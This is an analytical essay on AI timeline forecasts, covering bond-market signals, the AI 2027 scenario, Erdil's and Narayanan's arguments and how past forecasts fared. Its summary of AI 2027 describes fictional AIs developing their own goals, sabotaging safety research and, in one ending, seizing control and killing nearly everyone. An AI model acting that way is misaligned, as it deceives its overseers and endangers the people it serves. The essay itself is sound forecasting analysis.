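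A simple version of the standard theory shows how large the effect should be. Let C₀ be a person's consumption today and C_T their consumption in T years. If a person who is twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much, the price today of a bond that pays one dollar in T years, adjusted for inflation, is

P = e^(−ρT) × (the expected value of C₀/C_T).

Here ρ is impatience, which is 1% a year in the table. Ordinary growth is 2% a year, and the bond runs for ten years. The payment is worth nothing in futures where the person is dead. The interest rate is −ln(P)/T.

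| What investors expect within ten years | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary growth for certain | 3.0% |
| A 10% chance that consumption grows tenfold | 3.9% |
| A 50% chance that consumption grows tenfold | 8.8% |
| A 10% chance of extinction | 4.1% |
| A 50% chance of extinction | 9.9% |

If investors gave transformative AI even odds of arriving within ten years, real interest rates would be far above anything in recent American history. The low rates in 2023 are therefore strong evidence that bond investors did not share the views of forecasters like Kokotajlo. But a 10% chance would add only about one percentage point. The real rate on ten-year American government bonds rose by more than three points between 2021 and late 2023, mostly because central banks were fighting inflation. A one-point effect would be hard to detect among movements of that size, so the low rates were compatible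 with investors giving short timelines a modest chance.

It is unclear how far to trust bond prices as a forecast of transformative AI. The usual reason to trust market prices is that anyone who knows better can profit by correcting them. But someone who expected transformative AI and bet on rising rates might have lost money for years before being proved right, and couldn't spend the winnings if the result were extinction. Buying shares in chipmakers was an easier way to act on the same belief, and it has little effect on bond prices.

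The theory also treats everyone as a single average consumer. Workers who expect AI to take their wages have good reason to save more, so that they own some capital before it happens. That would push interest rates down, so a fall in rates could be a sign that people take AI more seriously.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a 2025 paper by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, tested the market's reaction more directly by looking at US bond yields around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors expect transformative AI sooner, simple theory predicts that long-term yields would have risen. On average they fell, and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, this means investors came to expect less growth or to see extreme outcomes, such as extinction or extraordinary abundance, as less likely. The paper covers only a small number of releases,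 so other news from the same weeks may have affected the result. Yields could also have fallen because worried workers were saving more, which would suggest that people had come to expect transformative AI sooner.

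## Written arguments for short and long timelines

Essays and scenarios give the reasoning that surveys and markets mostly leave out, though often without probabilities. They can also cover things that the forecasting models omit, such as how a government would react if a rival stole its best AI. They persuade readers because their parts fit together, but a coherent story can still be unlikely.

### Detail and probability

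A story can't be more likely than its least likely step. If a story has six steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 26% chance (0.8⁶). A seventh step would lower that chance, but it might make the story more convincing by helping readers picture how events would unfold. In Filan's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the *AI 2027* team wrote a scenario partly because it feels more real to people than an abstract argument.

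Critics can also misuse this arithmetic. A forecast date usually depends on only some of the steps in a scenario, so an unlikely detail that doesn't affect the date is no reason to change it. For example, Lifland gives perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals that the AIs in *AI 2027* end up with, but AI could arrive in 2027 with quite different goals.

It helps to separate the claims that a forecast date depends on. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, identifies three in the usual case for short timelines: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after. Someone who gives the first claim a 60% chance, the second 60% if the first is true, and the third 50% if both are true should give superintelligence a 36% chance and rapid transformation an 18% chance.

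Choosing the most likely event at every step leads to the opposite mistake. Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always picks the most likely next month will never include such an event, even though the chance of at least one in two years is 52%. Arguments for long timelines have a similar weakness, because they hold only if every fast route to AGI fails. If three independent routes each had a 20% chance of working, the chance that all three fail would be only 51%.

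### Counting orders of magnitude

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 from 2019 to a preschooler and GPT-4 from 2023 to a smart high-school student. He then asked how much effective compute had grown between them and when it would grow that much again. Computation was growing by about half an order of magnitude each year (one order of magnitude is a factor of ten), and better algorithms added about another half. His best guess was about five more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a range of three to six.

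Aschenbrenner also expected gains from "unhobbling", which means letting a model use abilities it already has, for example by giving it tools or time to reason. He argued that a second jump as large as the one from preschooler to high-school student would produce AI that could do an AI researcher's job. Many copies of it could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year.

The count has held up well. At Alexander's estimate of 10.7-fold growth a year, effective compute will have grown almost 90,000-fold, or nearly five orders of magnitude, between GPT-4's release and the end of 2027. Reasoning models also look like the unhobbling that Aschenbrenner expected.

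The comparison with schoolchildren is much weaker. Erdil (2025) objects in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that nobody knows how impressive a system must be before it can do most remote work, or therefore how much progress is still needed. AI's mix of abilities also doesn't match that of a human at any age. Since then, AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, yet none of the models that Hong tested on Epoch AI's own work met the standard expected of an employee.

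### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. The plot has six main steps:

1. In 2025, AI agents are unreliable, but coding agents sometimes save their users hours or days.
2. By early 2026, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast as people would alone.
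3. In early 2027, AI comes close to automating all coding. China steals OpenBrain's model, which tightens the race.
4. During 2027, each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. Going from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year.
5. The AIs develop goals of their own, and staff find signs that they are sabotaging safety research.
6. A committee from the company and the government votes on whether to slow down. In one ending it races on, and by 2030 the AIs control almost everything and kill nearly everyone. In the other it slows down for a few months, and the company builds AIs that turn out to share its aims.

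The date of superintelligence depends mainly on how soon AI automates coding and how fast AI improves afterwards. The theft and the vote have little effect on the date.

The scenario is weak evidence for 2027 in particular. Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, when 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median. That median had moved later by publication, but moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. Lifland says the team did not derive the plot from the published timelines forecast, which mostly explained their reasoning.

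The team tried for some time to write a good ending to the scenario in which making AI safe takes longer than two or three months, but they couldn't find a version of international politics that seemed realistic. A few writers' failure to imagine a long deliberate slowdown is limited evidence against one, but forecasters should take it into account.

The most doubtful step is going from automated coding to superintelligence in a year. METR's findings at Anthropic support the earlier claim that AI would speed up research, but nobody has yet observed what happens after AI takes over the rest of the work.

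### Erdil's case for several decades

In a 2025 essay, Erdil gives a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, and a 30% chance that this happens within ten years.

Erdil's argument starts with the revenue of the chipmaker NVIDIA, which sold about $100 billion of AI chips in 2024. Erdil estimates that people in jobs they could do from home earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and uses this as the revenue AI would need to reach to automate those jobs. Going from $100 billion to $20 trillion takes between seven and eight doublings, or seven to eight years at one doubling a year.

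Erdil expects the growth rate to fall by about 30% each time revenue doubles. If the first doubling takes one year, the second takes 1.4 years, the seventh takes 8.5 years, and all seven together take 26 years. The main precedent is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after adjusting for inflation.

A software intelligence explosion could break this pattern. Erdil gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months in the next decade without much growth in computing power. Erdil argues that an explosion is unlikely because researchers' jobs are messier than coding tests, experiments need chips and data, and many algorithms work only in very large training runs. Erdil admits that these arguments "are not very strong", and thinks an explosion is about as likely as not if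 they are wrong.

AI would also need a great deal of computing power to do everyone's remote work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but Erdil puts their advantage at less than tenfold on tasks such as online research. He therefore expects AI to need at least as much computation as the brains of the people it replaces, which is about 10¹⁵ operations a second per person. In late 2024, NVIDIA's data-centre chips could together perform 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, enough to match only four million brains.

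That limit matters for automating all remote work but hardly affects the automation of AI research. Even 1% of those chips would match 40,000 brains, far more than the number of researchers at a leading AI company. Someone who accepts Erdil's estimate can therefore still expect a Superhuman AI Researcher soon. The argument against a fast transition then depends on experiments and data, where Erdil concedes more uncertainty.

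Revenue growth since 2025 has also weakened the case. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue doubled about two and a half times in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Growth slowed in the autumn, so the levelling-off that Erdil predicted may still come, but it would start from a much higher level.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they separate four stages: better AI methods, products that use them, people's adoption of those products, and, slowest of all, adaptation, in which organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. When factories switched to electricity, owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they had rearranged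 whole factories around portable power, which took about 40 years.

This argument is mainly about transformative AI. The pair expect slow effects even if capabilities keep improving rapidly, so a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would not by itself prove them wrong.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan adds that reliability has lagged behind capability. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, so a company could hand those over. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, which would make it nearly useless for automation. Narayanan's group tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan also estimates that writing and debugging code was only about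 a third of software engineers' work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would get through only 1.5 times as much work.

The best reply is that AI research can escape most of these delays, because the company that builds an AI can use it the same day, without waiting for customers, regulators or new laws. Narayanan answers that better AI would still face limits outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials that take 10 to 15 years. Those limits are a good reason to expect a gap between superintelligence and its effects, but a poor one to expect later automation of research. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens raises a separate objection, accepting that the effects may be gradual at first but denying that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

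Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. None of the work had yet reached the highest level of automation on Anthropic's scale. Narayanan replied in September that delegating tasks is different from making faster progress. Many software teams already had AI write nearly all their code, but they were releasing software only moderately faster. Two months later, METR found that progress had roughly doubled in pace and that AI was the main cause. This answers part of Narayanan's objection, but it doesn't show that AI can do the work without people to define the tasks.

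The pair's position has shifted slightly. In a 2025 guide, they said the AI as Normal Technology thesis would hold even if AI improved its own capabilities. In the 2026 keynote, they defended it "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, which they said self-improvement could cause. A forecaster can therefore use their account of slow adoption for most futures and still assign some probability to a sudden break.

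### The missing abilities

Continual learning means learning on the job from experience and correction. A new employee may be of little use in the first week but indispensable after six months. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it starts each new task from the same place, apart from any notes it can read. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called continual learning "a huge bottleneck" in the subtitle of a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. In an interview with the Limitless Podcast, he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040.

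Models also need far more data than people to learn a new skill. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". If most jobs depend on these abilities and more training of the same kind won't supply them, AGI requires a new idea, and trends in test scores can't predict when someone will have it.

By November 2026, Patel still thought these gaps kept AI from doing most jobs, but no longer thought they implied long timelines. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) notes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace Patel's video editor. Patel argues that AI only has to become good at AI research, because it can then help find the missing abilities, and thinks this could bring as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

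The reply works only if AI can do the research without those abilities. Patel argues that it can, because researchers can measure success, for example by how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu objected that defining a measure the AI can't exploit is most of the work. Patel answered that machine-learning researchers can make the necessary data themselves, and cited a study that traced more of the progress in initial training since 2019 to better data than to better model designs. His answer addresses the supply of data but not the choice of measure. The models' failure to design useful evaluations for METR lends some support to Wu's objection.

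### Patel's change of mind

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025, they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without doing either, and that this weakness matters less in AI research because an AI company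 mainly wants a training method that works, while mathematicians want to understand something. Someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, about two years earlier by combining ideas that researchers already had.

Patel's comparison is persuasive about finding ideas but less so about testing them. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but a new training method may need a large and expensive run before anyone knows whether it works. If experiments are the bottleneck, as Erdil argues, AI could produce promising ideas far faster than a company could test them.

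Patel's new estimate is also not independent of the other 2027 forecasts. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, worked with Patel on significant parts of the essay, which also cites METR's assessment of Anthropic.

Others changed their forecasts in the same month. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, gives a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the changes but worries that some people are overreacting, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also argues that many of them were catching up with older evidence. If so, the cluster of revisions doesn't mean that the technology changed that much in one month.

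### The debate of 27 November 2026

Two weeks after that essay, Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. They agreed on more than Patel had expected. They disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) puts Erdil's estimate at around 20% and Kokotajlo's above 50%. In the discussion itself, Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years.

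Erdil attributed the gap to their disagreement about the software-only singularity, also called a software intelligence explosion. He thinks the evidence is too weak to expect, say, ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably speed up a lot. He expects this speedup to remove current weaknesses, such as the need for so much data, fairly quickly. They also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people, which matters more for the outcome than for the date.

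Erdil has moved towards shorter timelines too. The 2025 essay gave 10% over ten years, or about 1% a year, and Erdil now gives 10–20% over three years, or 3–7% a year. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, while the essay's median for remote work alone was about 2045. Patel's summary doesn't define full automation, so it is unclear how large the second change is.

A rough calculation shows how much of the disagreement over dates comes from the explosion. Suppose an explosion before 2029 would guarantee full automation by 2040. Erdil's 20% chance of such an explosion and 50% overall chance of full automation by 2040 then imply a 37.5% chance of full automation by 2040 without such an explosion (20% + 80% × 37.5% = 50%). If Erdil kept the 37.5% but raised the chance of an explosion to 50%, the overall chance would rise to 69%. The median could then be as early as 2029, depending on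 how quickly full automation followed the explosion.

For 2027, Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence. Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game sold on the large online shop Steam, and AI-controlled robots that can do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. The games would be a good test of the missing-abilities argument if the AI had to learn each one as quickly as a person does, without practising it beforehand.

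## How earlier forecasts have fared

Many older forecasts can now be checked against what happened, though it is too early to score Kokotajlo's and Erdil's predictions for 2027. Most forecasts of test scores and revenue were too low, but several famous predictions by scientists and executives had dates that were too early.

### Eighteen months of panel forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. Many of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025, so the comparison includes Todd's own answers.

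| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most others lower | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above the average of every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most people 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
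| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most people 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expect in six months will take six to 18 months. That rule depends on which of their public statements someone chooses to score, so it is less reliable than a comparison of answers to the same question.

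Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of AI progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the score, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. Forecasts that extend benchmark scores in a straight line will nearly always be too low while the scores are small.

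Some forecasters did get FrontierMath right. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast in AI Digest's survey about 2025 was 40% by the end of that year, and the result was 40.7%. Most of the panel forecast a lower score than that for the end of 2026. The survey's forecasts were too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% against an actual 82%), and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs (88% against 81%). The survey's respondents may have followed AI more closely than the average panellist.

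### The surprise in mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 didn't expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, as Todd notes, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

Other groups were closer but still far off. Tetlock and Karger report that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027. In June 2026, the median date on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was still December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, and the question requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so their date includes time for peer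 review.

Journalists who followed the field were no better prepared. In August 2026, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* described the prize problems as "as far out of reach for AI as they are for humans". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted AI's progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called his forecast "pure fantasy".

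Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Arguments that AI can't do most jobs until it learns continually also rely on a gap between what AI does well on tests and what it would need to do next. The mistaken forecast about mathematics is a reason to trust such arguments less, but only a modest one, because a computer can check a proof, while few jobs have such a clear test of success.

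### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

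| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives 65, so if the questions were independent, the results would favour the experts' view of AI by 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If a single surprise about that pace explains all four results, together they provide about as much evidence as one question, or roughly 3 to 1.

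The experts' advantage also disappears outside AI. Over all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, but the superforecasters less so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. A habit of expecting slow change probably helped the superforecasters on climate technology and hurt them on AI.

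Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend algorithm. Someone who predicts a benchmark score far from its trend therefore needs a specific reason.

Superforecasters had made similar errors before. Sarma and colleagues describe contests that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated benchmark progress by the widest margin. Machine-learning researchers improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, meaning their probabilities came closest to matching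 how often the predicted events happened.

Forecasters have not always erred in the same direction. In an earlier Metaculus tournament, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, they also underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

### How *AI 2027* was graded by its own writers

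*AI 2027* predicted much faster progress than most forecasters did, so its record helps to show whether forecasts of rapid progress are too aggressive. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

A pace multiplier compares the time a change took in the scenario with the time it actually took. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, after about two months. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months. The simplest calculation divides two by six, which gives a third of the predicted pace. Lifland put the group's official figure for valuation at 44% in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts.

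In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points rather than 13, or about a fifth of the forecast pace.

In the scenario, AI automates coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and becomes superintelligent at the end of that year, after 33 months. At 65% of that pace, these milestones would take 32 and 51 months.

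| Pace relative to *AI 2027* | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

These dates assume the pace stays the same. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which moved their 65% dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% also depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, where progress was mostly on pace. They averaged within each category first so that computing power would not dominate the result. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, and using the median would move the forecast date for automated coding seven months earlier. Their choice is sensible, because they are less sure what computing power can achieve than how much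 of it there will be, but 65% is still better read as the low end of a range.

The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction is used. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario's speed, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph the forecasters had shared, which contained an error. The lower grade is fairer for a public record because readers saw the graph.

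The most misleading grade was the 17% for AI's uplift to AI research. Second Thoughts argued that this grade mattered more than the rest because the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they had lowered their estimate of uplift for early 2025, so the real starting point was lower than the scenario's. Suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.6, but it really rose from 1.1 to 1.35 (made-up figures). Measured from 1.3, uplift rose by 0.05 of the expected 0.3, or 17%. But the full rise was 0.25, or 83% of what was predicted. The low grade is good evidence that AI was helping less than the scenario assumed, but not that its help was growing slowly.

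By July 2026, new data had raised the overall estimate to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. Part of the rise came from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions. *AI 2027* also underestimated revenue, with its leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, by Todd's figures.

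The scenario did worse on politics and competition. It gave the leading American company a lead of three to nine months, but Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead at zero to two months. The scenario also described China merging its AI projects, but this had not happened by August 2026. The largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion, though the group suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this.

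### Predictions that came too early

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 well-known predictions. Five had come due by September 2026, and four of them had failed.

The oldest forecast in the ledger is from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, advised people to stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists grew by 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. The ledger records whether AI had displaced radiologists, so the result refutes Hinton's career advice more clearly than his claim about accuracy.

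Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The ledger marks both predictions as missed, along with one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025. At Anthropic itself, Claude was writing more than 90% of merged code by November 2026, so the prediction came true there at most about a year late. That fits Todd's rule for company leaders.

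The one success was Yudkowsky's bet against Christiano that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's system earned a gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems. The bet shows that Yudkowsky thought the odds were good, but he may not have thought the result likely.

The one-in-five success rate in this list is not a reliable estimate of how often AI forecasts are too optimistic. The list favors the predictions that drew the most attention, and a bold claim about 2025 can be checked long before a cautious one about 2045.

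Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Because nearly everyone made this forecast, its success is little help in deciding which of them to trust.

### From a track record to a date

A forecaster who is right about benchmarks can still be wrong about what follows. One commenter on Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, one of ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap afterwards. Accurate predictions in the first story don't test whether the leap will happen. Second Thoughts similarly argued that the fast and slow camps predict much the same things before very capable AI arrives. Lifland replied that useful evidence would appear earlier but would need careful interpretation. Measurements of AI's contribution to AI research provide such evidence, but another record score on a coding test provides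 little.

In the 2022 tournament, participants who were more accurate on the 38 resolved questions did not hold consistently different views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and the long-range questions were about risk rather than when AGI will arrive. Still, the result does not support the idea that the forecasters who best predicted recent benchmark results must also have the best AGI dates.

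Past errors are also a poor guide to the size of the next one. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, but METR's findings in November 2026 implied a larger speed-up than a newer model from the *AI 2027* group had predicted. Slowing all the group's forecasts by a third would have adjusted the newer one in the wrong direction.

Most of the people who graded these forecasts had a stake in the result. Todd graded his own forecasts, and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario. Kokotajlo then moved his forecast for an Automated Coder one month earlier because of the grade. Anyone can check the outcomes, so the main risk of bias is in which predictions the graders include and how they average them. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) limits that freedom by stating in advance what evidence would change each verdict. It grades three of Aschenbrenner's eight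 main predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four are still open or too early to grade.

Past errors are best used to correct forecasts of the same kind. The panel has repeatedly been too low on benchmarks, so its expectation that time horizons will reach eight hours only in 2030 deserves little weight. Correcting its AGI date needs a separate argument, because that date also includes the time for AI to become cheap enough, go on sale and convince most of the panel, and the benchmark results don't show that the panel has misjudged any of those steps. Halving the wait until the panel's overall median of about 2057 would move the date to 2042, but it would assume that those steps will also take half as long as the panel expects.

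## Which assumptions move the date

Changing one input to the AI Futures Model moves its date for an Automated Coder (AC) from 2028 to 2049, which covers almost the whole range of the 2026 forecasts. Other inputs move the date by a year or two, and some hardly change it. The table compares what the main forecasts assume.

| Forecast | Milestone | What sets the requirement | Growth of computing power and staff | Feedback from automation | Main bottleneck | Median |
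|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | The brain, the genome and evolution | Training budgets double every two years, up to a limit | None | Cost of training | 2050 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AGI | Cotra's anchors | Rises as AI attracts investment | Software and chip research | Training computation | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | HLMI | Respondents' judgement | Left to respondents | Left to respondents | Left to respondents | 2047 |
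| GATE, 2025 | AGI | Cotra's anchors | Rises with the economy | Research and the wider economy | Investment | 2034 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 (Lifland) | AC | METR's time horizons | Slows after 2030 | Coding, then research taste | Chips for experiments | Mid-2032 |
| Kwa for METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | Share of tasks AI can do now, and how fast it rises | 2.6-fold and twofold a year until 2029, then slower | Research tasks | Tasks left to people | 2032 |
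| Forecasting Research Institute, May 2026 | AGI, on sale and recognised by the panel | Panellists' judgement | Left to panellists | Left to panellists | Left to panellists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | AC | Coding uplift, revenue and time horizons | Same projections as December | Coding, then research taste | Chips for experiments | November 2027 to January 2030 |
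| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | METR's estimate of AI's effect on progress | Recent pace continues in most methods | In some methods only | Research taste | 2027 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Judgement | Revenue growth slows | 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 | Data, experiments and chips | 2040 |

### The shape of the capability trend

The input with the 21-year range is how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. Kwa, who reports this in the February note for METR, thinks time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to narrow the range much.

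The longest 80% horizon was about three hours in April 2026. For a simplified calculation, suppose the next doubling takes 4.3 months and an AC needs an 80% horizon of either one or ten working years.

| Each doubling takes | One working year | Ten working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | July 2028 | November 2028 |
| The same time | August 2029 | October 2030 |
| 10% more time than the last | May 2031 | August 2034 |

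The shape of the curve also determines how much the required horizon matters. Raising the horizon tenfold delays the date by about five months if doublings get faster, but by more than three years if they get slower. The AI Futures Model has a wider range partly because growth in chips also slows in its later years, which pushes late dates back further.

Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings put the AC in late 2029. Replacing the accelerating curve with a plain exponential moved the date to 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. Keeping the exponential but shortening the doubling time to about four months, the recent rate, moved it back to 2030. Someone who rejects the accelerating curve can therefore still reach an early date by assuming the recent rate will continue. Kokotajlo doubted that the other settings should stay fixed in these tests, because on an exponential curve AI never beats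 people at tasks of every length. The required horizon would then need a new interpretation.

The AI Futures Project reported that in spring 2026 Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. If the time horizon starts at three hours and the doubling time stays constant, Kokotajlo's change brings the date forward by 16 months. He also cut the required horizon from three years to one, which brings the date forward by only six more months.

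All these dates rely on METR's tasks, and AI has very different horizons on other work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check, the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. It also estimates that on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's. At one doubling every 4.3 months, the horizon on the easily checked tasks is 19 months ahead of the horizon on METR's, and the one on the company tasks is four to seven months behind.

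Naam's 33-fold gap for company work is much larger than Redwood's. But Naam compared horizons at 80% success, which erratic performance on messy work shortens more than horizons at 50%, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to. They still support different forecasts, because Naam's gap is growing and Redwood's doesn't seem to be growing quickly.

### Diminishing returns and experiments

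With median inputs, the model behind *AI 2027* gave a superhuman coder in January 2027. The December 2025 model gave December 2031 for the same milestone. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

- Two years come from a smaller effect of AI on research before it can do all the coding.
- One year comes from slower projected growth in computing power and staff.
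- One year comes from counting the computing power that experiments need. The old model counted only labour.
- One year comes from new estimates of other inputs, mostly about time horizons.

Only 0.6 years of this clearly comes from new test results, because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the forecasters expected.

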